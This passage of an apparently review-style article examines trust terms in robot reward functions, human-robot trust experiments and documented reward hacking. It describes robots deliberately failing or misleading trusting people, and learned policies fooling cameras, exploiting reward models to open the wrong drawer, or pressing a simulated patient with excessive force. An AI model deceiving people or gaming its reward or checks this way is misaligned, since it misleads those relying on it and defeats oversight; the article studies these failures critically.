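Simulations can also show how much a design depends on its assumptions, if researchers test the robot with simulated people who break them. Guo and colleagues did this by testing every combination of assumed and actual behaviour rules. The stress tests in EED Gym are narrower. They change the settings of the simulated people but keep the same formulas, so they cannot expose a mistake in the formulas.

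A rise in simulated trust is much weaker evidence, because the same formula is used to reward the robot and later to measure its success. Realistic parameter values help only partly. Bhat and colleagues took the starting trust and gains of their simulated people from earlier participants, but they still had to choose the behaviour rule. Their simulated people also follow the Beta model exactly, unlike some of the real participants Guo and Yang studied.

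The simulations also leave out the main harm that the trust terms are supposed to prevent. Yu and colleagues warn that trust will collapse when people discover that a robot has deceived them, but in their model an exposed lie lowers trust by a fixed amount, no more than correct advice raises it. Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation could lead people to stop using the robot, but their simulated person always continues to the fifteenth site. The 65-point loss from honesty in their mission therefore includes what the team lost by giving up the lies, but not any gain from keeping a person who would otherwise have quit.

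## Experiments with people

No published experiment appears to have trained a robot by reinforcement learning with a trust term in the reward and then tested the learned policy on people. The closest experiments used *planners*, programs that choose each action using a model of the task and the person instead of learning by trial and error. Only a few of those planners had a trust term. The others tracked trust, exploited it or raised it by other means, and people's responses to them indicate what a trust term would have rewarded.

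### Clearing a table

In Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues' *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot arm and a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person can either let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
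|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

This reward has no trust term. Trust affects the reward only by changing what people do. Someone who doubts the robot will stop it from taking the glass, and the team then misses the 3 points.

The robot can't observe trust directly, so Chen and colleagues built a *trust-POMDP*, named after the partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The robot assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust and uses two formulas to revise these probabilities after every move. The researchers fitted both formulas to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. One formula predicts that trust rises when the robot succeeds, falls when it fails, and stays level or dips slightly when the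 person steps in.

The other formula predicts whether the person steps in. If they think the robot will succeed with probability b, they let it carry on with probability

σ(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure)

where σ is the same function as in the card game's behaviour rule, the two r values come from the reward table, and b rises with trust.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a person being doubtful (b = 0.5 for every object) and being trusting (b = 0.9). The table shows how much the robot can learn from one reach.

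| Object | Doubtful person lets it carry on | Trusting person lets it carry on | Probability of "trusting" if person lets it | Probability of "trusting" if person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 71% | 53% | 43% |
| Fish can | 27% | 80% | 75% | 21% |
| Wine glass | 5% | 86% | 95% | 13% |

The robot learns a great deal when it reaches for the glass, but it may lose the glass. It learns almost nothing when it reaches for a bottle, because people have little reason to stop it.

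The same numbers show why the robot builds trust without being rewarded for it. If the robot never fails, reaching for the glass earns an average of 0.14 points with the doubtful person and 2.57 with the trusting one. A planner that looks far enough ahead will therefore move the bottles first, so that people have seen it succeed before it reaches for the glass.

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with a "myopic" one, which treated people's behaviour as independent of trust and went for the glass first. The robot always succeeded in both experiments. In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos and chose when to step in. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, a medium effect (d = 0.4, p = 0.006). Participants stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass than with the myopic robot. The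 difference in scores was larger in the experiment with a real robot, which had 20 participants, ten in each group (d = 1.5, p = 0.004). Nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and participants stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass.

Trust ratings rose at a similar rate in both groups, so the better scores came from leaving the glass until people trusted the robot, not from winning more trust overall. The experiments did not include a robot that always starts with the safest object, so they can't show that estimating trust from moment to moment was necessary. The evidence that trust improves the predictions is also modest. The formula with trust fitted the data slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it had at least three more adjustable parameters.

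### Failing on purpose

A robot that never fails always benefits from more trust. Chen and colleagues then gave the robot a 90 per cent chance of breaking the glass. If the person lets it try, the team loses an average of 7.8 points (0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3), so the robot does better if the person steps in.

When the robot could not fail deliberately, the planner sent it to the glass first, while trust was still low and people were likely to stop it. The researchers then allowed deliberate failures and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot started with the can, which tested the person's trust. If the person stepped in, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went for the glass on its third move, without failing on purpose. If the person let it take the can, it inferred that trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass.

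The cut in the bottle reward reduces the loss from dropping three bottles from 3 points to 0.9. Dropping them is now worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass, compared with about 38 percentage points under the original reward.

Another planner maximised trust instead of the team's score. It also reached for the glass first, because an intervention barely lowers trust while a broken glass lowers it a lot. But it did not check whether the person would step in, and it never lowered the trust of someone who would not step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs it averaged −1.67 points, against −1.33 for the planner that maximised the score. The difference is statistically clear but small (d = 0.1). Both averages are worse than the 0 points a person would score by clearing the table alone, because the robot has to reach for every object and cannot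 leave the glass to the person.

The robot's deliberate failures and the comparison with the trust-maximising planner took place only in simulation, so no participant worked with the robot that failed on purpose. This is easy to miss because the paper's abstract describes the deliberate failures directly after the two experiments with people. The robot's model of how trust falls after a failure did come from people, who had watched a robot fail in videos.

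Chen and colleagues regard the deliberate failures as a way to calibrate trust. The robot is likely to break the glass, so a person who steps in correctly expects trouble with the object that matters most. Their arm cannot speak, and dropping a bottle of water harms nobody. They also argue that telling people about a weakness may not be enough. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers may ignore this after thousands of miles without trouble.

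On the other side, the robot is perfectly able to lift a bottle. Dropping one gives the person false evidence, and it works only if the person believes the failure is real. Chen and colleagues' model in fact assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Anyone who found out would have a reason to dismiss later failures, including real ones. A single trust score also hides part of the harm, because the drops make people's expectations more accurate for the glass and less accurate for the bottles. (The researchers acknowledge that trust may have several dimensions.)

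The method is deceptive even if it leaves people with an accurate view of the risk to the glass. Its best defence is that the robot has no honest way to warn them, but this argument is weak for most real machines, because an arm that can drop a bottle on purpose could also stop short of the glass and wait.

### Robots that exploit trust

The robot and the person in the table-clearing task have the same goal. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied what happens when the person and the robot have different goals and the person doesn't know the robot's. "Trust" here means assuming that the robot's actions are sincere attempts to achieve its goal, not attempts to influence anyone.

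A robot can model the person in four ways. A *conservative* robot acts as if the person already knows its goal. An *optimistic* robot assumes that it can make the person believe anything. A robot can also treat the person as *rational*, someone who knows it may be trying to influence them, or as *trusting*, someone to whom this does not occur.

In the example, a robot and a person set a table, each making two trips with up to two plates per trip. Each scores one point for every plate that ends up on the table, and loses points for each of their own trips equal to a weight times the square of the number of plates carried. The weight is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. In the last two rows, the person starts out fairly confident that the robot's weight is low.

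| Robot's model of the person | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's goal | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe anything | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

In the last row, the robot tricks the person by carrying only one plate. Carrying a second plate adds three times the weight to the robot's cost and one point to its score, so a sincere robot brings two plates whenever its weight is below 1/3. A trusting person who sees it bring one concludes that its weight is higher, and carries two. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. A rational person with the same starting belief isn't fooled. But a rational person who started with no idea of the robot's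 weight would also carry two plates, so suspicion is only a partial defence.

Misleading the person sometimes left them better off. In a second simulation, the robot and a simulated person had to push a table to a target. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over, and both finished with lower costs than under the conservative or optimistic strategy. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, misleading them could do worse than either strategy.

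Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a pendulum on a simulated cart, with help from a robot. The robot was meant to keep the pendulum upright and get the person involved. One version always helped, while the other, inspired by the trusting model, pushed the pendulum off balance at the start of the task. With the second version, people controlled the cart for more of the time (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of it (p < 0.05).

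The volunteers were also misled. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the helpful version and 3.45 for the other. Yet they felt they understood both robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05), so asking people whether they understand a robot would not have revealed the deception.

Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where patients can come to depend too much on a robot's help. The study is small. It shows that people can be misled in this way, but because its unhelpful robot followed a fixed rule that the researchers wrote, it doesn't show that a planner would find this strategy with real people. The study matters for reward design because the robot's incentive to mislead came from the ordinary-looking goal of getting the person to do more of the work.

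### Planners with a trust term

Two planners with an explicit trust term have been tested with human participants. One, the drone's planner in Bhat and colleagues' 2022 search mission, used a fading event bonus. All 45 participants worked with the same kind of robot, so the experiment had no comparison without the bonus and cannot show its effect.

Participants responded differently to similar advice, and Bhat and colleagues sorted them into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust, which the Beta model predicted well. "Oscillators" had trust that swung quickly and was hard to predict. "Disbelievers" had low trust throughout and had expected less of automation from the start. The bonus did not account for these differences, because it depended on whether the recommended action turned out better than the alternative, not on the person's reported trust.

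A more informative comparison comes from Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. Thirty people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals while a robot car tried to merge into their lane, 20 times with each of three controllers. The robot estimated φ (phi), the driver's belief about how it would behave, from 0 for "it will push in" to 1 for "it will give way". The trust version minimised

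0.9 · H² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)²

where H is the uncertainty in that belief, from 0 to 1. The "influence" version aimed for high uncertainty, with a mild preference for seeming assertive. The adaptive version used the trust cost by default, and switched to influence for a whole merge when too many recent merges had failed or when the driver seemed to expect it to give way.

The trust cost is a proxy for trust that mostly measures predictability. If H is measured in bits, a driver who is 90 per cent sure that the robot will give way produces a cost of 0.20, and one who is 90 per cent sure that it will push in produces 0.28. A driver with no idea what it will do produces 0.93. A robot that always pushed in could therefore score nearly as well on trust as one that always gave way.

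People gave the version with the trust cost the highest trust ratings, with a median of 5 out of 7, against 3 for the adaptive version and 2 for the influence version. But drivers learned that it would give way and took advantage by blocking it more as the merges went on. The adaptive version held drivers back about as well as the influence version, and they trusted it somewhat more (p = 0.013). Mun and colleagues describe this as preserving trust, although a median of 3 is below the middle of the scale.

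The experiment shows that a trust term can raise reported trust and make the robot worse at its job. It does not isolate the effect of adding a trust term, because the influence version was rewarded for roughly the opposite behavior. Mun and colleagues tested a controller with neither term only against simulated drivers, which were programmed to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when the robot was predictable.

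Other recent studies with people have not tested a trust term. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* fitted a trust model to participants' behaviour but left testing a trust-managing policy to a future experiment. In Heron and Lau's *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people solved puzzles with a small talking robot. They trusted it more when it offered encouragement and help unprompted, provided it could understand their speech, but they did not solve the puzzles reliably better. The researchers had designed the robot's behaviour themselves, and they could not assign everyone at random because some participants dropped out.

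### Matching the person's priorities

In the 2024 simulation by Bhat and colleagues, a robot maintained trust without a trust bonus by adopting the person's weights for health and time. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested the same approach with people.

Every participant completed three missions of 40 sites, each with a different robot. The *non-learner* assumed that the person shared its weights. The *non-adaptive learner* estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still acted on its own weights. The *adaptive learner* adopted the person's weights. The non-adaptive learner is a useful control because it separates the effect of learning someone's priorities from the effect of acting on them.

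In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robot began with a good estimate of typical priorities, based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, it began with no information. Performance in the table combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each person had stated.

| Experiment and robot | Average trust (0–1) | Recommendations followed (of 40) | Performance |
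|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate, non-learner | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Good estimate, non-adaptive learner | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Good estimate, adaptive learner | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| No information, non-learner | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| No information, non-adaptive learner | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| No information, adaptive learner | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Bhat and colleagues found that adapting to people's priorities raised trust in a robot only when it started with no information about them. Estimating those priorities without adopting them made almost no difference. When the robot's starting estimate was good, adapting had no effect on trust, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future than on one that didn't learn (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it seem less predictable.

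None of the differences in performance was statistically significant. Scores varied widely between people and the groups were small, so a gain of a few points could still be real. Bhat and colleagues, whose 2024 chapter appears to cover the same 24 participants, give a likely reason for the similar performance. People could see the drone's estimate of the danger at each site and usually had enough information to decide for themselves. They made much the same choices with all three robots, and the adaptive robot differed mainly in recommending what they already intended to do.

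The second experiment is a warning to designers about rewarding trust directly. Trust rose by about half with no clear improvement in results, and a robot with a trust term in its reward function could have produced that increase by learning to agree with people. Agreement has some value, since participants also reported less workload and frustration, but it is not evidence of better advice and would not correct a person's poor judgement.

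### Following a faulty robot

Agreement cannot explain why people in a Georgia Tech experiment followed a robot that had just proved unreliable. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had an "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, lead each participant to a conference room. For some participants, it first went to the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had used to enter.

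All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers tested other faults with 16 more people. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experimenter telling some participants that the robot had broken down. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

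Suppose an evacuation robot earns one point for each person who follows it. In the main experiment, a robot that had guided people well and one that had guided them badly would both have earned the full reward, so a robot could not learn from this reward to guide people well. A reward for reliance would have worked in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiments, but only because the robot never failed, so every intervention was a mistake. To be useful in general, the reward has to depend on whether following the robot was the right choice, so the designer needs to know which exit was safe.

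The participants may not have trusted the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that people may have realised they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. These explanations weaken the study as evidence of overtrust, but the reward for reliance is still flawed because the robot would get its point whatever people's reasons were.

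The result also contradicted an earlier finding that participants in virtual environments did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger may make people more inclined to hand over responsibility. A trust model fitted to the virtual experiments would have predicted the wrong behaviour in the smoke-filled hallway.

Later experiments support the finding that people follow evacuation robots, but also show its limits. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* reports a study of 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and about 95 per cent followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The study mainly compared individuals with groups and one robot with several, so it does not directly repeat the test with a faulty robot.

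Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, report that participants in their earlier simulated evacuations often followed a crowd instead of the robot guide. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that more people followed the robot instead of the crowd when it explained itself. A robot rewarded for being followed would therefore have an incentive to explain its directions, whether or not they were right.

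*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* raises the further problem that people may wait for a robot to appear before they start to leave. A reward of one point per follower would not penalize the robot for this delay.

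## Cases in which robots exploited their reward

Researchers have recorded reinforcement-learning robots exploiting their rewards, both in simulators and on physical machines. A robot may fool the sensor used to calculate the reward, do harm that the reward does not measure, respond to badly chosen weights in the reward function, or take advantage of the rules for ending an episode.

### Fooling the sensor

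Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person compared pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. An algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot learned from that function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper in front of them, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

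Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, simulated an arm that had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At each step the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingertips near the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for having it stacked. The 0.25 was meant to reward grasping, since they assumed that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While designing the reward, they found the arm flipping the brick instead of grasping it, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Flipping a brick raises any point near its underside without the arm holding it. They published a video of the failure.

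In newer systems, AI may write the success detector. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. For one task, a person recorded a few minutes of fastened and unfastened zip ties and specified how accurate and fast the detector had to be. The agent wrote a program that finds the strap and the head of the zip tie in camera images and checks whether one passes through the other. The program uses two camera views because a strap that merely lies across the head can look fastened from one angle.

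The agent could not train on the test recordings or change how the test was scored. The agents that later improved the robot's policy could not edit the finished detector. They reached success rates of 99 per cent on several real tasks, with up to eight tries allowed per run.

These precautions prevent an agent from rewriting its own reward, but a robot can still find a position that fools both cameras. Training repeats whatever earns reward, so even a rare false positive can become common. If each view wrongly accepted 5 per cent of failures, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one failure in 400, but training could make the robot repeat that failure. Test recordings made before training cannot include the failures that a robot discovers later. The detector also supplies the success rate that the agents try to raise, so a false positive would look like progress. *When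 the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI-written robot programs, treats a score differently when the agent could see or query the judge while working.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A second camera would not help if the reward model incorrectly scored what both cameras showed. A *visual reward model* is a neural network that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction, so designers don't have to write a new reward for every job. *RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) reports that its model brought learning on a real robot closer to the results with human-provided rewards. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained on more than a million recordings, which raised success rates to between 2.4 and 4.5 times those of the best alternatives in several uses.

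*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what else a robot learns from such a model. The researchers told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on Robometer's scores. They determined which drawer the arm had opened from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which Robometer did not receive as input. They also ran the trained policies on a real arm.

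| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer as the reward model, the arm opened the right drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong one more often. Neither the success rate nor the reward model's overall accuracy would have revealed this problem. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. The overall figure is high because most failures are runs in which the arm achieves almost nothing.

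The average scores explain why both outcomes became more common. For the starting policy, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Training with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy multiplies the probability of each run by a factor proportional to

e^(r/β)

where r is the run's score and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1/β is 2 and every run scores exactly the average for its outcome. Successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong drawers from 14 to 23 per cent, close to the measured 27 and 25. Robometer does not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. It only has to score it well above a failed attempt.

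Liang and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of error by training Robometer to give a score of zero to videos paired with instructions for other tasks. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer still identified the type of task but not the drawer specified in the instruction. They recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

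They also propose a check before training, which involves running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average score of the wrong-object runs with that of the runs they could replace. This took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. It works only for failures that someone has thought to label.

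The fix, shown in the last row of the table, was to return every object that the instruction did not name to its original place in the simulator, redraw the images and score those instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earned almost no extra reward. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

None of these sensors measured danger, so a safety example has to be hypothetical. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for every second that its camera detects a person within a metre. It can avoid the penalty by taking a detour or by carrying its box high enough to block the camera's view. If blocking the view is quicker, training will favour it, and the robot will approach people it can't see.

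### Harm that the reward leaves out

Finding a good reward function takes many attempts, and designers now use language models for much of this work. The influential system Eureka (2023) gives a model the simulator's code and a task description. The model writes several reward functions as programs, and a simulated robot trains with each one. Eureka scores the trained policies and returns the results to the model, which revises the best reward function, and the cycle repeats. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka produced rewards of human-expert standard in 83 per cent of 29 simulated environments.

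*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka cannot define good performance on its own, so a person still has to supply the score it uses to compare policies. If that score does not account for a kind of harm, nothing in the search favors reward functions that prevent it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* how searching for reward functions in simulation can remove safety terms. Simulated robots can often score higher by overexerting their motors, so the search tends to favour reward functions that don't penalise high torque. A policy from plain Eureka did not move a real four-legged robot. Ma and colleagues then told the language model that writes the reward functions to include terms for stability and smoothness, and had it choose how to vary the simulated physics during training. The new policies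 covered an average of 4.64 metres of a five-metre track. With the new reward but no variation in the physics, the robot still covered 4.17 metres, which suggests that the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that use language models to write rewards, including in Assistax, a simulator for assistive robots. One policy, trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch, scored well on the simulator's standard reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is 60 times the discomfort threshold that Mulkana and colleagues used for their robot arm. The problem came to light because the policy did badly on a separate Assistax score based on human preferences. The standard reward must have given little or no weight to force.

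Watching the robot might not have been enough. When two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies for task completion, their ratings correlated fairly closely with the benchmark score on tabletop tasks (0.78) but only weakly in Assistax (0.36). Contact force is hard to see, which also limits systems such as *RDA* (2026). RDA has a vision-language model watch the trained robot, while Eureka gives its model only numerical summaries of the reward. A video can reveal a clumsy or failed movement that averages conceal, but the model also needs force readings to judge whether a scratch hurts.

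In the same comparison, simulated humanoids could earn high rewards for walking and crawling while flailing about. Two policies the researchers scripted by hand, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much. Because neither policy was learned, the fault lay in the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in software, in which a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and outscored human players by 20 per cent on average without finishing the race.

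### Badly chosen weights

Popov and colleagues' arm also went through a phase in which it did not stack its brick, because the reward for holding the brick stopped before the reward for stacking began. Suppose this gap lasts ten steps, or half a second, and 100 steps remain. With their final weights, holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25, and a successful stack earns 90 × 1 = 90. If a dropped brick earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only when more than about 28 per cent of attempts succeed. An arm that is still learning to stack therefore earns more by holding the brick, so it gets little practice at stacking. The reward function that worked best also included a reward for moving the brick closer to its target.

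*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people arrive at such weights. Its 30 participants had research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. Each had an hour to train a simulated agent to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when not thirsty, and at each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received 40 dollars, and another 10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

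Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. Most of these reward functions still worked when the food and water were close together. The failures usually happened because participants rated how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up. Twenty-five participants (83 per cent) reasoned this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned accumulated reward.

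One participant, for example, gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though they seem sensibly ordered. If the food is nine steps away, a lucky trip earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 10 while eating and −9 on the thirsty walk back, an average of 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 most of the time and −1 about one step in ten, an average of about 0.17.

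Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, meaning tuning a reward function so closely to one learning algorithm or its settings that it works badly with others. For the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, they retrained agents on each person's reward functions with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a discarded reward function did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded function kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one.

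The 68 per cent figure depends on a lenient definition of overfitting. A difference of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per 200-step episode, counted as overfitting. The test also did not account for the algorithm settings that participants had chosen, so some may have made a poor final choice.

Booth and colleagues provide stronger evidence from separate computer experiments. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A designer who tunes a safety weight for one algorithm therefore has reason to retest it after changing the algorithm or its settings.

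The same habit of rating situations separately could make a safety term backfire. In a hypothetical workshop, a robot earns 0.1 for every second it stays more than a metre from people, and 5 for handing someone a tool, which takes 60 seconds within that metre. Staying away for those 60 seconds earns 6, so the robot never delivers anything, even though the designer correctly rated a delivered tool far above a second of distance. Ma and colleagues warn that an oversized safety term can make a robot too cautious, and the freezing robot is the extreme case.

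### Exploiting the end of an episode

Robometer's published training recipe penalizes the robot for each step, rewards predicted progress, and ends the episode when Robometer estimates the probability of success at above 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied this threshold to runs of their drawer task, the estimate exceeded it in 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer runs and 73 per cent of the successful ones. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore the more reliable way to stop the penalties. After training with this recipe, the arm opened the wrong drawer 11.1 percentage points more often and the right one 5.7 points more often. The progress predictions come from the same model and may contain the same error, so the ending rule is probably only part of the cause.

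A rule that ends an episode early can also weaken a safety limit. In ENPIRE, a robot that leaves its safe operating range immediately fails the task, and the system resets it. This is sensible when only success is rewarded, because ending early earns nothing. But suppose, hypothetically, that a designer adds a penalty of 1 point per second to encourage speed, and success earns 30 points. A robot early in training that needs 60 seconds and succeeds half the time averages 15 − 60 = −45 points. If it breaks a safety limit after five seconds, it loses only 5, so it has an incentive to break the limit. Deducting points for the time left in the episode, plus a penalty for the violation, would remove that incentive.

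### How often robots exploit their reward

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but not how common it is, because researchers tend to report reward functions that failed in surprising ways and seldom count those that caused no trouble. Popov and colleagues describe three failures without saying how many versions of the reward they tried.

Even when a study counts cases, the rate may apply only to its own tasks. In the walking and crawling tests, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. But there were only two raters, both researchers on the project, and they agreed less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task.

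In their second task, Luo and colleagues used Robometer to train a simulated arm to stack a red cube with a similar-looking decoy nearby. How often the arm stacked the decoy depended on where the two cubes were placed. In one arrangement, the share of runs in which it stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 per cent. When they swapped the cubes, the share fell from 18 per cent to zero.

Booth and colleagues come closest to measuring how often designers make mistakes, because they recruited people before knowing who would make one. But their figure of 53 per cent applies to an hour's work on a toy problem. A team building a real robot would have more time to test its reward, but also far more terms to get wrong.

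Published cases probably also over-represent failures that are easy to see. Anyone watching a video can tell that a robot arm has flipped a brick, but researchers needed a separate score to detect the force on the patient's arm. None of the robots in these cases had a trust term. The recorded exploitation of trust terms comes from simulations such as the card game, in which researchers could count every lie.

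## Why optimising a proxy for trust or safety goes wrong

A robot can exploit its reward even when every sensor works and the reward weights look sensible. Training keeps the policies that score highest, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the reward overestimates how good it is.

### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a designer scores 100 policies by asking people how much they trust the robot. Each score is the policy's true merit plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. On average, the highest of 100 scores is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5 units above the mean. Merit and error have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, and the winner's true merit is only about 1.8 units above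 average.

Searching more policies still yields a better one in this case, although the designer overestimates it by more than before. The policy that looks best out of 10,000 seems 5.4 units better than average but is actually 2.7 units better.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can remove that benefit. An extreme score then most likely comes from one enormous error and reveals almost nothing about merit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are independent of merit and have a sufficiently heavier tail, picking only the very highest scorers is no better than picking at random. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

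*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective a designer can be before scores stop tracking merit among the candidates selected. By its formulas, if the correlation between score and merit is 0.99 and the errors in the score follow a bell curve, the designer could take the top one in 50 billion. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it can be unwise to go beyond the top 14 per cent. With such errors, the designer would need a correlation of 0.99995 to take the top 1 per cent safely. The correlation in the trust example is only 0.71, so by the same rule of thumb no selection would be safe.

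A trust rating has a maximum, which limits its errors, but searching through more policies can still lead to a worse choice. Suppose true merit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and people rate 99 per cent of policies accurately. The other 1 per cent flatter people and get a rating of 1 whatever their merit. A designer who picks the top-rated policy gets an average merit of 0.78 when choosing from 10 policies, 0.61 from 100 and 0.45 from 1,000. The last figure is the average for all policies, because the top-rated policy out of 1,000 is almost always one that flatters people.

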